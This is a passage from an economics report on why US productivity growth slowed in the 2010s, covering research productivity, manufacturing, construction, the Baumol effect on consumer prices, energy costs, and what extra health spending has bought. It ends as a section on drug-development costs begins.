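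These findings are strong evidence of a long-run trend but a weaker explanation of the 2010s. Research productivity had been falling for decades, and growth was still fast in some of them because research effort rose almost as quickly as research productivity fell. If effort grows by 4.3 per cent a year and research productivity falls by 5.1 per cent, each year's growth rate is only about 0.8 per cent lower than the previous year's, so TFP growth of 1.5 per cent would fall to 1.4 per cent after ten years. The trend could explain a sudden halving of productivity growth only if, after 2004, research productivity fell much faster than usual or effort stalled.

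### Evidence that research still pays

Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang reach the opposite conclusion in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025). They point out that if research productivity in private firms were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, managers should have noticed and cut their R&D budgets, yet R&D spending has grown. Using confidential census records for manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they estimate how much more productive a firm's plants are in the year after it spends more on research. Doubling R&D was associated with a rise in TFP of about 0.7 per cent in 1977–91 and 1.3 per cent in 2008–18.

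The financial return on research also rose. Assuming research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, an extra dollar of accumulated research added about 9 cents to a firm's annual revenue in the early period and 23 cents in the late one.

Ando and colleagues argue that national productivity did not accelerate because research now becomes obsolete faster, as rivals replace each other's products sooner. They estimate that the share of its value that research loses each year rose from about 12 to 32 per cent. The return on research after subtracting this loss may not have risen at all. The estimates of obsolescence are imprecise, and the argument rests partly on ruling out other explanations, such as higher interest rates or higher pay for scientists.

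Lashkari and Pearce also study manufacturing and find that R&D raises productivity less than it used to. They estimate how strongly R&D affects an industry's productivity over the following four years. Their estimate for TFP is between a third and a half smaller with data from 1987–2022 than with data from 1987–2006. The years after 2006 include too few four-year periods for a separate estimate.

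The two results are less contradictory than they look. Ando and his co-authors mainly compare firms in the same industry and year. When a phone maker develops a better product and takes customers from a rival, it gains revenue that the rival loses, so its research pays well even if the industry gains little. Lashkari and Pearce's industry estimates include the rivals' losses. In their estimates for single firms, much of the decline disappears once they allow for changes that affect all firms at once.

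Patent data support the same conclusion. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links US patents to census records for firms in every industry and finds that patents per dollar of R&D have risen since 1977. A given percentage increase in a firm's R&D is now associated with a larger percentage increase in its patents, and firms whose patents grow faster still have faster growth in sales per worker. The part of that growth common to all firms, regardless of their own patenting, fell after 2002.

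This is good evidence that researchers have not run out of ideas, at least ones worth patenting. It is weaker evidence against Bloom and his co-authors, who measure growth and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's discoveries. If so, research could benefit the firm that does it as much as ever but do less for the economy as a whole. Changes unrelated to research, such as in regulation or market structure, could also have lowered growth across all firms.

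### The case of US manufacturing

Productivity growth slowed the most in manufacturing. In the official statistics, manufacturing output per hour grew by 3.3 per cent a year in 1987–2010 and fell by 0.3 per cent a year in 2010–23. Manufacturers do more than half of US research, but manufacturing is a small enough part of the economy that its slowdown reduced national productivity growth by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

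Part of the measured collapse comes from the choice of price indexes and dividing year. Gordon and Ryu use price indexes that account more fully for quality improvements than the official ones do, which raises growth after 2010 from −0.3 to 0.7 per cent a year. But it raises earlier growth by more, so the slowdown widens to 4.1 percentage points. Moving the dividing year to 2005, to avoid the distortion from the recession, reduces the slowdown to 3.5 points, and leaving out computers reduces it to 2.5.

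Gordon and Ryu attribute much of the remaining slowdown to imports. In the average manufacturing industry, imports rose from 13 to 28 per cent of the US market between 1988 and 2018. Manufacturing output had grown by 3.3 per cent a year before 2000, but according to official figures it was no higher in 2023 than in 2000. Gordon and Ryu argue that foreign competition reduced sales and profits, which led firms to cut investment and research, and that engineers who no longer worked near a factory found fewer ways to improve production.

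Even so, productivity kept rising until 2010, partly because the least efficient plants closed first, which raised the average, as restaurant closures did in 2020. Once the plant closures slowed, it became clear that the surviving plants had not been improving.

There is good evidence that rising imports slowed output growth. Across the 18 industries other than computers, output grew more slowly in 2000–10 where imports had gained more market share, with a correlation of −0.69. The evidence that lost output then lowered productivity growth is much weaker. By 2018 imports supplied 97 per cent of the US clothing market and only 5 per cent of the market for petroleum products, yet productivity growth slowed more in petroleum (by 6 percentage points) than in clothing (by about 4).

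Gordon and Ryu accept that imports explain only part of the slowdown, and also point to regulation, shortages of skilled workers and diminishing returns to research. Their clearest example of regulation is food manufacturing, where firms hired staff for quality control and paperwork after a 2011 food-safety law. From 2010 to 2023 the industry's capital grew by 2.1 per cent a year, but its output grew by only 0.2 per cent a year. Safer food may be worth the cost, but it is not counted as extra output. Robots did little to offset these problems, since they made up only 1.1 per cent of manufacturers' equipment spending in 2021.

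Lashkari and Pearce find that growth in manufacturing output per hour fell by about 4 percentage points and TFP growth by 1.1 to 1.4 points. These figures can misleadingly seem to leave most of the slowdown to capital, because their measure of TFP treats purchased materials as an input, alongside labour and capital. If materials make up half the value of a factory's output, producing 1.2 per cent more from the same inputs raises value added, the factory's contribution to GDP, by 2.4 per cent. The fall in manufacturing TFP growth is therefore considerably larger by the value-added measure used for the whole economy.

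### Which causes would last

Of these explanations, the financial crisis most clearly implies a temporary slowdown. Lost investment can leave output permanently lower, but growth should recover once firms start investing again. The end of the computing boom implies ordinary or slow growth until another technology of similar importance arrives. Weak dynamism could last indefinitely, since badly run firms can survive as long as credit, regulation or a lack of competition protects them.

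Falling research productivity would be the most lasting problem. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. No country can do that indefinitely by moving more of its workers into research, so growth would eventually depend on a rising population or on machines that do research. Fort and her co-authors cite a more hopeful possibility from work by Ekerdt and Wu, that measured research productivity fell because the expansion of research drew in people less suited to it. If so, the decline would end when research stopped expanding.

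US productivity growth has recovered since 2019, so the slow growth of the 2010s was not permanent there. The recovery does not fit the crisis explanation especially well, because it came more than a decade after the crisis and most other rich countries have not had one. It also does not disprove the pessimistic view of research, since growth recovered for several years in the 1990s too, while the long-run decline continued.

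## Why prices rose for some basic goods and services and fell for others

Productivity grows much faster in some industries than in others, which over time changes what things cost. Between October 2010 and October 2026, US rents rose by 81 per cent, while the prices of durable goods, such as cars and furniture, rose by only 12 per cent. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) and the bureau's index levels for 2010. The effect of uneven productivity growth on prices, known as the Baumol effect, explains much of the gap between goods and services, but rents have risen too fast for it to be the whole explanation.

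### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect is the rise in the relative cost of services, such as hospitals and universities, whose productivity grows slowly while their wages keep up with wages in the rest of the economy. The economist William Baumol described it in the 1960s.

Take an economy with only furniture factories and barber shops. At first an hour of work pays $20 in either place and produces one chair or one haircut. Labour is the only cost, so each sells for $20. Productivity then grows by 3 per cent a year in the factories and not at all in the barber shops.

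Suppose the price of a chair stays at $20. Each hour of factory work brings in 3 per cent more money every year, and competition for workers raises factory wages at the same rate. Barber shops have to match those wages or lose their staff. A haircut still takes an hour, so its price also rises by 3 per cent a year. Whenever wages are equal across sectors:

> growth in the slow sector's relative price = productivity growth in the fast sector − productivity growth in the slow sector

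After 24 years, a haircut costs about $41 and a chair still costs $20. Nobody is worse off, because an hour's pay still buys one haircut and now buys two chairs instead of one. Haircuts have become more expensive relative to chairs but not relative to wages.

Growth in output per hour for the whole economy is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. With spending split evenly, it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0, or 1.5 per cent a year. If people keep buying equal numbers of chairs and haircuts, however, haircuts take up a growing share of their spending, so overall growth falls even though neither sector's growth rate has changed.

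| Invented example | Start | After 24 years | After 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage and price of a haircut | $20 | $41 | $83 |
| Price of a chair | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Haircuts' share of spending | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The decline depends on what people buy. If they bought enough extra chairs to keep their spending evenly split, growth would stay at 1.5 per cent. Similar arithmetic appears in models of AI-driven growth, where a few slow tasks can limit the gain from speeding up all the others.

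Spending in the United States has shifted slowly toward services. Services rose from 60 per cent of the consumer price basket at the end of 2009 to 63 per cent in September 2026, and their prices rose about 1.3 per cent a year faster than those of goods. If productivity grew more slowly in services than in goods by the same amount, the extra three percentage points of spending lowered annual growth by only about 0.04 percentage points. The full effect is probably larger, because the basket leaves out the medical care and schooling that employers and governments pay for.

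Hours of work have also shifted between industries. The OECD's *Productivity patterns across industries* reports that manufacturing and agriculture each lost about 0.8 percentage points of total hours between 2019 and 2024, while professional services and information services each gained about as much. Such shifts slightly raised productivity growth in 2023–24. But the calculation excludes health, education, public administration and real estate, so it provides little evidence about the services where the Baumol effect should be strongest.

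### How to tell the Baumol effect from other causes

A service can also become more expensive because regulation makes it harder to produce, firms with market power widen their profit margins, or it needs land that is in short supply. Comparing prices with wages helps to separate these causes from stagnant productivity. If productivity in a service doesn't grow and nothing else changes, its price rises exactly as fast as wages, so a faster rise needs a further explanation.

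Market power should appear as a growing gap between firms' revenue and costs, and scarce land as a growing gap between house prices and construction costs. The effect of regulation is harder to isolate because regulation can reduce productivity, protect existing firms from competition or make land scarce.

Average hourly pay in the US private sector rose by roughly two-thirds between October 2010 and October 2026. The table compares this with the change in consumer prices. Most of the price indexes are set to 100 for 1982–84, so their levels in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release for October 2010 also show how much prices had risen between 1982–84 and 2010.

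| US consumer prices | Change, 2010–26 | Change relative to wages (approximate) | Yearly change relative to all prices, 1983–2010 | Yearly change relative to all prices, 2010–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | +81% | +8% | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Restaurant meals and other food away from home | +76% | +6% | +0.1% | +0.8% |
| Education and childcare | +61% | −4% | n/a | +0.3% |
| Electricity and piped gas | +56% | −6% | −0.5% | +0.1% |
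| All items | +54% | −8% | 0 | 0 |
| Groceries | +49% | −11% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| New vehicles | +31% | −22% | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| Clothing | +13% | −32% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| All durable goods | +12% | −33% | −2.5% | −2.0% |
| Phone, internet and other communication | −13% | −48% | n/a | −3.5% |

Prices for restaurant meals and education, which need a lot of labour, have risen roughly in line with wages, as the Baumol effect predicts. The wage figure is too approximate for a gap of a few per cent to be meaningful.

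### Housing and construction

Rents have risen faster than wages, and since 2010 the gap between rents and other prices has grown about twice as fast as before. Slow productivity growth in construction is one likely cause.

In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) find that real output per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. From 1950 to 1969, construction prices rose at the same rate as prices in the whole economy. After 1970 they rose 2.1 percentage points a year faster.

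Higher input costs explain very little of the rise in construction prices. The prices of building materials followed the general price level, and pay per worker rose only 0.14 points a year faster in construction than elsewhere. Builders' revenue relative to their costs rose by about 0.02 per cent a year, so wider profit margins were not an important cause either. The remaining explanations are that productivity fell or that the price index is faulty.

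The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* notes that output per worker in the whole economy doubled between 1970 and 2020, growing about 1.4 per cent a year. If construction productivity had stayed flat, the Baumol effect would have raised the relative price of construction at about that rate, which is roughly two-thirds of the 2.1 points. The remaining third would require construction productivity to have fallen.

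Goolsbee and Syverson counted homes to avoid relying on the price index. Builders completed 2.63 single-family homes per employee each year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But new homes became larger, so the floor space built per employee rose by 0.5 per cent a year, only a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. Floor space per employee showed no clear trend for blocks of flats.

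Homes have also improved in less visible ways, such as better insulation. According to the Richmond Fed, Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy estimate that failing to count these improvements lowered measured productivity growth by at most 0.5 percentage points a year. With that correction and some smaller ones, construction productivity would have been roughly flat. Construction has therefore clearly fallen far behind other industries, but it is less certain that builders have become less productive.

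Construction productivity has shown no sign of lasting improvement since 2010. The number of homes built per worker collapsed in the financial crisis and had only returned to about its earlier level by 2020. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that if construction productivity had grown by 1 per cent a year since 1970 instead of falling by 1 per cent, national productivity growth would have been about 0.18 percentage points a year higher.

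In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) blame land-use rules. They show that homebuilding is capable of rapid progress, since the number of homes started per construction worker changed little from 1900 to 1940 but rose quickly from then until 1970. It then fell sharply, at about the time when local governments were tightening their control of development. Car makers kept improving, from 4.8 cars per employee per year in 1939 to about 25 in 2020, according to the NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*.

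In their model, officials are less likely to approve a large project than a small one, so builders propose smaller ones. A manager can oversee two sites of 100 houses each more easily than 100 sites of two houses each, so small projects keep firms small. Small firms have less reason to invest in new methods, because they can spread the cost over fewer houses.

Several facts fit this account. Firms with fewer than five employees provide two-fifths of the jobs in building new single-family homes, compared with 2 per cent in manufacturing. The share of homes built in large projects has fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20.

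D'Amico and colleagues estimate that US homebuilders would be about 60 per cent more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing. They assume that half of the correlation between firm size and productivity is causal, but have no direct evidence for that fraction. Large builders may have higher measured productivity simply because they build more standardised houses or subcontract more of the work to firms whose staff are not counted as their employees. An increase in regulation equal to the gap between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with only about 5 per cent less revenue per construction employee.

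Construction productivity has also been weak outside the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson report that output per construction worker fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries with OECD data. Changes in land-use rules could be the only cause only if other governments made changes similar to those in the United States.

Construction costs are only part of what people pay for housing. According to D'Amico and colleagues, the cost of building a basic standard house rose by 18 per cent after inflation between 1985 and 2021, and construction costs explain little of the difference in house prices between places. Most of that difference therefore comes from the price of land, including permission to build on it.

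Many economists conclude that looser building rules would make housing much cheaper in expensive cities. If they are right, a rise in demand should raise prices more and add fewer homes in cities where building is difficult. *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2026) finds no such difference between US cities and suggests that relaxing the rules may not make housing more affordable.

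They measure demand by growth in a city's total income. Furth objects that total income depends on housing supply, since a city that builds few homes has no room for more earners. Louie and colleagues reject this objection in *Response to Furth (2025)*. Their *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) argues that supply responds to prices in much the same way everywhere, but accepts that supply is relevant and that a cheaper building technique would matter. A comparison between cities would also miss a tightening of the rules that happened everywhere at once, so their result weakens the explanation of low productivity less than it weakens the explanation of why San Francisco costs more than Atlanta.

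### Solar panels, batteries and household energy bills

The cost of new solar plants has fallen by 87 per cent since 2010 and that of onshore wind farms by 55 per cent, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). The figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that tracks the cost of new power projects. Large batteries cost $192 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2024, 93 per cent less than in 2010 (IRENA, 2025). Balkan Green Energy News reports that their cost fell by nearly 30 per cent more in 2025, to about $140.

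Battery costs have fallen by about 18 per cent a year on average, and faster recently. Solar power has stopped getting cheaper, at least for now. Its levelised cost (the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it produces) rose from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. In IRENA's report on 2025 costs, Dardour and Zamora (2026) expect further declines up to 2035, but smaller than in the past.

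Solar plants with enough batteries to supply power around the clock can now compete with fossil fuels on cost in sunny regions. According to pv magazine, their power costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 from new coal plants in China and more than $100 from new gas plants worldwide.

Household energy prices have not fallen comparably. US prices for electricity and piped gas have risen by 56 per cent since 2010, slightly more than prices in general and somewhat less than wages. Before 2010, household energy prices were falling by 0.5 per cent a year relative to other prices, but that decline has stopped. A kilowatt-hour is the same product as in 2010, so unmeasured quality improvements cannot explain the difference.

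Cheaper solar power does little to lower electricity bills, partly because bills also pay for power lines, maintenance and older power stations. If generation makes up half of a bill and new solar plants supply a tenth of the power, halving the cost of solar lowers the bill by only 2.5 per cent. Solar power also started out much more expensive than power from coal or gas. Most of the fall in its cost only brought it level with them, which made solar worth building but did not make electricity cheaper than before.

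Fuel prices can easily outweigh these savings. The OECD reports that European electricity prices in 2023–24 were still about twice their pre-pandemic level. In the United States, petrol cost only 16 per cent more in October 2025 than in October 2010, but then rose 37 per cent in one year. Energy price comparisons that end in 2026 include that jump.

### Food and childcare

Since 2010, groceries have become about 11 per cent cheaper relative to wages, while restaurant meals have become slightly more expensive. Restaurant prices have risen about 1 per cent a year faster than grocery prices over that period. Groceries and restaurant meals depend on the same farms, but a restaurant meal takes far more labour to prepare and serve, so the comparison is a fairly good test of the Baumol effect.

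Between 1983 and 2010, however, the gap was only about 0.2 per cent a year, probably because low-paid workers' wages lagged behind the average for much of that period. The Baumol effect requires wages in the slow sector to keep up, so the lag kept restaurant meals cheap. In the past decade, low-paid workers' wages have risen faster than the average.

Food away from home fell from 5.9 to 5.3 per cent of the consumer basket between the end of 2009 and September 2026, while groceries rose from 7.8 to 8.2 per cent. Unlike the consumers in the example of chairs and haircuts, people seem to have responded to higher restaurant prices by eating out less than they otherwise would have, which limits the drag on overall growth.

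Farming's share of working hours in rich countries has kept shrinking, but its productivity is hard to judge over short periods. In 2024, for example, exceptionally bad harvests reduced French farm productivity. Food factories have clearly done badly. In a study for the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, Gordon and Ryu find that productivity in US food manufacturing grew very slowly before 2005 and fell afterwards. Groceries have still become modestly cheaper relative to wages, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as farms, shops and imports. Measured against other consumer prices, it has been slightly faster since 2010 than before. These figures are a poor measure of whether food has become better, because grocery price indexes barely account for wider choice.

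Childcare is close to a pure case of the Baumol effect. One adult can look after only a few toddlers, and most parents would see more children per carer as worse service rather than higher productivity. The law often limits the number of children per carer, but many parents would want similar staffing anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the cost is due to regulation.

The official index combines childcare with school and college fees, and childcare makes up only about a quarter of it. The combined index has risen by 61 per cent since 2010, a little less than wages. It rose by 5.7 per cent a year from the end of 1997 to 2010 and has risen by 3.0 per cent a year since. College tuition has a larger weight than childcare, so this slowdown is only weak evidence that childcare prices are also rising more slowly than before 2010.

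### Manufactured and digital goods

An hour's pay buys about 50 per cent more durable goods than it did in 2010, and nearly twice as much phone and internet service. Some of this gain is better quality rather than lower prices, so the sticker price of a new car may have risen by more than the 31 per cent in official figures.

Goods have kept getting cheaper relative to services even though output per hour in American factories has barely risen since 2007. The Baumol effect could not explain this if it worked only within the United States, but Americans buy many of their goods from abroad, so the prices of goods also depend on productivity and wages in countries such as China and Mexico. The official figures for factory output also miss more quality improvements than consumer price figures do.

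Relative to all consumer prices, the prices of durable goods fell by 2.5 per cent a year before 2010 but by only 2.0 per cent a year afterwards. For new vehicles, the decline slowed from 1.7 to 1.0 per cent a year. This fits the pattern of productivity growth among makers of durable goods, which slowed most in industries with complex products, such as cars, machinery and electrical equipment.

Some digital prices have risen recently. Mobile phone service cost 3 per cent more in October 2026 than a year earlier, after rising nearly 6 per cent in August alone. Prices of computers and related equipment rose almost 6 per cent in the three months to October, but that is too short a period to show that their long decline has ended.

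## What extra health spending has bought

Health care is the largest of the labour-intensive services whose costs tend to rise with wages. Spending on it rose from about 5 per cent of US GDP in the 1960s to 18 per cent in 2024. Longer and healthier lives are a better measure of the value of that spending than prices alone, because doctors can now treat diseases that they could do little about in 2000. By that measure, Americans got far more for their money between 2000 and 2010 than they have since, although causes outside medicine, such as drug overdoses, account for part of the difference.

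### Spending and life expectancy

US health spending rose from about 13 per cent of GDP in 2000 to about 17 per cent in 2010, and then grew at roughly the same pace as the economy. It was 18.0 per cent of GDP in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to the American Medical Association, close to its share for most of the previous decade. The main exception was the pandemic, when the share jumped from 16.7 per cent in 2019 to 18.7 per cent in 2020, on a slightly narrower measure in *International Comparison of Health Systems* by KFF, a US health-policy research group. By 2024 that measure had fallen to 17.2 per cent.

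Other rich countries followed a similar path at a lower level. OECD's *Health expenditure in relation to GDP* reports that health spending's share of GDP rose almost continually in the 1990s and 2000s and was fairly stable after the 2008 financial crisis. The OECD average was 9.3 per cent in 2024. Among the larger and richer members, the share ranges from 10.0 per cent in the Netherlands to 12.3 per cent in Germany, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2026).

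Life expectancy at birth is the number of years a newborn would live on average if death rates stayed as they were in the year of birth. In the US, it rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 78.7 in 2010 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). By 2019 it was 78.8, a gain of about five weeks over nine years in which the country spent more than a sixth of its GDP on health.

Life expectancy in comparable countries rose by 1.2 years over the same period, according to Voronoi's *U.S. Life Expectancy is Falling Further Behind its Peers* (2025), which uses KFF data. US life expectancy was 2.2 years below theirs in 2000 and 4.1 years below in 2023.

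The pandemic then cut US life expectancy to 76.4 years in 2021. It recovered to 79.0 in 2024, the highest on record but only 0.3 years above the 2010 figure. The average in comparable countries was 82.7, according to KFF's *How Does U.S. Life Expectancy Compare to Other Countries?* (2026). In 2023, life expectancy was still below its pre-pandemic level in 13 OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Healthcare quality improving but financial pressures rise* (2025).

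Better medicine can account for only a small part of the latest rise in US life expectancy, which was 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024. Arias and colleagues attribute 45 per cent of the improvements to fewer accidental deaths, a category that includes most drug overdoses, and another 11 per cent to fewer COVID-19 deaths. Fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer together made up less than 16 per cent.

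The age-adjusted death rate fell again in 2025, by 4.6 per cent, to the lowest level ever recorded. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, warn that the population estimates for 2024 and 2025 use different methods. This seems to have a large effect on the death rates. Deaths among people aged 85 and over rose by 1.1 per cent but their death rate fell by 7.6 per cent, so the estimated number of people that age must have grown by 9 per cent in a year, which is implausibly fast. The improvement among young adults is more reliable, because the number of deaths also fell, by more than 10 per cent among people aged 25 to 34.

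Health spending has started to outpace the economy again. It grew by 7.3 per cent in 2025, the third year in a row above 7 per cent, according to the American Hospital Association. Most of the growth came from people using more care, while health prices rose moderately. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* gives government projections that health spending will rise from 18.4 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 20.6 per cent in 2034.

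### Why counting treatments misses better ones

Official statistics on health output mostly track services, such as hospital stays, doctors' visits and prescriptions. This can get the direction of change wrong. Suppose surgeons replace an operation that needs a $10,000 hospital stay with one that costs $6,000 and lets the patient go home the same day. The prices of hospital stays and day surgery have not changed, so the official deflator stays flat. Spending falls by 40 per cent, so the statistics record 40 per cent less output, even though the patient is just as well.

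The Bureau of Economic Analysis therefore also publishes an experimental account organised by disease. It covers about 260 conditions and draws on a survey of about 30,000 people a year and millions of insurance records. Output in this account is the number of patients treated for a condition, and the price is everything spent on one patient's condition in a year. In the surgery example, output stays the same and the price falls by 40 per cent.

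Measuring health care by disease does not by itself make it look more productive. Between 2000 and 2019, the cost of treating a condition rose 1.4 per cent a year faster than general inflation, while the official health price index rose 0.45 per cent a year faster. This is probably because doctors moved patients to newer, more expensive treatments. If those treatments work better, part of the increase reflects higher quality, which the account cannot show.

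Calvin Ackley, Abe Dunn, Eli Liebman and John Romley add the missing adjustment in *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector* (2026). They put a dollar value on a year of healthy life and subtract the value of any health gain from the new cost of treatment:

> quality-adjusted price index = (new cost − value of a healthy year × extra healthy years) ÷ old cost

The hepatitis C drug Sovaldi, introduced in 2014, shows how adjusting for quality can change a measured price. A course cost about $105,000, against $81,000 for the older drug, interferon, and gave patients an average of 1.12 more healthy years. Even at a low value of $50,000 a year, the extra health is worth $56,000. Subtracting that from Sovaldi's price and dividing by interferon's gives a price index of (105,000 − 56,000) ÷ 81,000, or about 0.61. The sticker price rose by 30 per cent, but the quality-adjusted price fell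 by 39 per cent.

Ackley and his co-authors reject the simpler method of dividing the cost of treatment by the health it produces, because it can imply an absurdly low value for life. In their example, the cost of a patient's cholesterol treatment rises from $1,000 to $2,000 while life expectancy rises from 10 to 15 years. The cost per year of life rises by a third, which counts as a price increase under the simpler method. This implies that the five extra years are worth about $670.

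Their own method has the opposite weakness, because modest health gains can produce enormous growth in measured output. Suppose a $20,000 treatment used to add 0.5 healthy years and now adds 0.6. If a healthy year is worth $100,000, the improvement is worth $10,000, so under this method the old treatment was worth only half as much as the new one. Measured output doubles, although the health gain rose by only 20 per cent.

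### How the result depends on its assumptions

Ackley and colleagues compare the lifetime cost of care across the whole health system at the treatment costs of 2000 and of 2019, holding the population's underlying health constant. Adjusted for general inflation, that cost rose from about $513,000 to $673,000 per person, while life expectancy rose by 2 years.

The economists cut the 2-year gain by 30 per cent, to 1.4 healthy years, because people spend some of the extra time in poor health. They then raise it again because, they argue, obesity and drug abuse were making the population less healthy, and medicine had to offset that before life expectancy could rise at all. Their preferred increase is 30 per cent, which brings medicine's contribution to 1.82 healthy years, at a cost of about $88,000 each.

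If a healthy year is valued at $150,000, the quality-adjusted price of health care falls by 1.29 per cent a year relative to general inflation, whereas the official deflator for the sector rises by 0.24 per cent a year. Correcting the deflator adds this gap of 1.53 percentage points to official TFP growth of 0.16 per cent, which raises it to about 1.7 per cent a year.

The table shows the same arithmetic for all four sets of assumptions. The last three columns give TFP growth in per cent a year for different values placed on a healthy year.

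| Share of health gains credited to medicine | Healthy years gained | Extra spending per healthy year | At $100,000 | At $150,000 | At $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rise in life expectancy | 2.0 | $80,000 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Less 30% for years in poor health | 1.4 | $115,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus 30% for worsening underlying health | 1.82 | $88,000 | 0.6 | **1.7** | 4.8 |
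| The same, plus 60% | 2.24 | $72,000 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

All twelve results are above the official 0.16 per cent, though the lowest only barely. They depend most on the dollar value given to a year of life. US estimates of the value of preventing one death run from $6 million to $20 million, which Ackley and colleagues translate into at least $150,000 for a year of life. Using $150,000 without assuming that underlying health was worsening gives 0.9 per cent, about half the preferred figure.

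That doubt is reasonable. The correction comes from research on people over 65 between 1999 and 2012, which found that medicine's contribution was 60 per cent larger than the observed gain in health. Ackley and his co-authors lowered the figure to 30 per cent for the whole population because younger people may be healthier. Other research they cite finds that in the United States only about a tenth of premature deaths are attributable to health care or the lack of it.

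The estimates also differ greatly by age. About 85 per cent of the gain in life expectancy came after age 65, but only about half of lifetime spending occurs then. Quality-adjusted prices therefore fall by an estimated 2.1 per cent a year for older people alone, compared with 0.7 per cent for all ages on the same assumptions. Spending on younger patients may be less effective, or its benefits may appear decades later, as when treating high blood pressure at 50 prevents a stroke at 75.

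Most studies of heart attacks, pneumonia and heart failure, where the link between treatment and survival is clearest, find that quality-adjusted prices have fallen quickly. Research on 13 conditions with many patented drugs found that quality-adjusted prices had risen, but it projects that they will fall for 12 of the conditions once the patents expire.

The 1.7 per cent is not comparable with productivity growth in an industry such as retailing, because it values health by what people would be willing to pay for it, whereas most of the national accounts use market prices. It also does not show that the money was well spent at the margin, since comparable countries spend much less and their people live longer. KFF's comparison of deaths in 2021, summarised in its *International Comparisons*, traces the gap in life expectancy mainly to chronic disease, COVID-19 and substance use, which health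 systems can only partly control.

### The same calculation from 2010

Life expectancy rose by 2 years between 2000 and 2019, and 1.9 years of that gain came before 2010. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the calculation starts in 2000 or 2010.

If treatment costs grew at a steady rate, lifetime spending rose by about $79,000 in the first ten years and $82,000 in the next nine. Under the preferred assumptions, an extra year of healthy life cost about $46,000 before 2010 and about $900,000 afterwards. The $900,000 figure is very imprecise because published life expectancy figures are rounded to a tenth of a year, but no plausible rounding brings it near $150,000. If the official figures are held at their average for the whole period, productivity would have fallen by roughly 0.8 per cent a year after 2010.

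This calculation's weakness is that it ties medicine's contribution to the change in life expectancy. A fatal overdose at 30 removes about fifty years of life, so many such deaths can offset steady progress against heart disease among the old. Medicine would have had to add about half a year of healthy life between 2010 and 2019 for its quality-adjusted price to rise only as fast as inflation, and about one year for productivity to grow by 1.7 per cent a year.

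Comparable countries give some idea of whether that is realistic, as their doctors have much the same drugs and techniques. Their gain of 1.2 years comes to about 0.84 healthy years after the usual deduction for poor health. If American medicine achieved as much, US health productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year in the 2010s. This assumption is generous because it attributes the whole gain to medicine, including any that came from less smoking. Even so, the resulting growth rate is well below the more than 4 per cent a year that the same method gives for 2000–10.

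Health care is about 17 per cent of the economy, so understating its growth by 1.5 percentage points lowers measured national growth by about a quarter of a point. But if the unmeasured gains came mostly before 2010, correcting for them raises growth in the 2000s by more than growth in the 2010s, making the national productivity slowdown larger.

### Britain's attempt to measure output directly

Britain has gone further than most countries in measuring what public services produce. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates healthcare productivity by estimating output from the number and type of treatments, then dividing it by a combined measure of staff, supplies and capital. Its annual figures also adjust for quality. The Productivity Institute's *Public sector productivity measurement issues trends challenges and outlook* calls Britain a leader in this work but warns that quality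 adjustments can credit a service with improvements it did not cause.

On these figures, healthcare productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year in the decade to 2019. This is the best evidence that a large health system became more productive in the 2010s, and it comes from a country where productivity in the rest of the economy grew very slowly.

The pandemic undid the earlier productivity gains. Productivity grew by 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 1.1 per cent in 2025, but was still 5.3 per cent below its 2019 level. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have been about 8 per cent above that level. Growth slowed to 0.7 per cent in the year to June 2026.

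The recent figures could change a great deal. They include no quality adjustment after 2023, and judging by past revisions, the final figure for growth in 2025 could be between −3.6 and 5.7 per cent. Early in 2025, Healthcare Management's *Healthcare productivity down 18.5% on pre-pandemic peak, ONS reveals* reported a shortfall of 18.5 per cent for the third quarter of 2024. After changes to data and methods, the estimate for 2024 as a whole is 6.3 per cent.

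### The cost of new drugs

In medicine, falling research productivity has been most obvious in drug development. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

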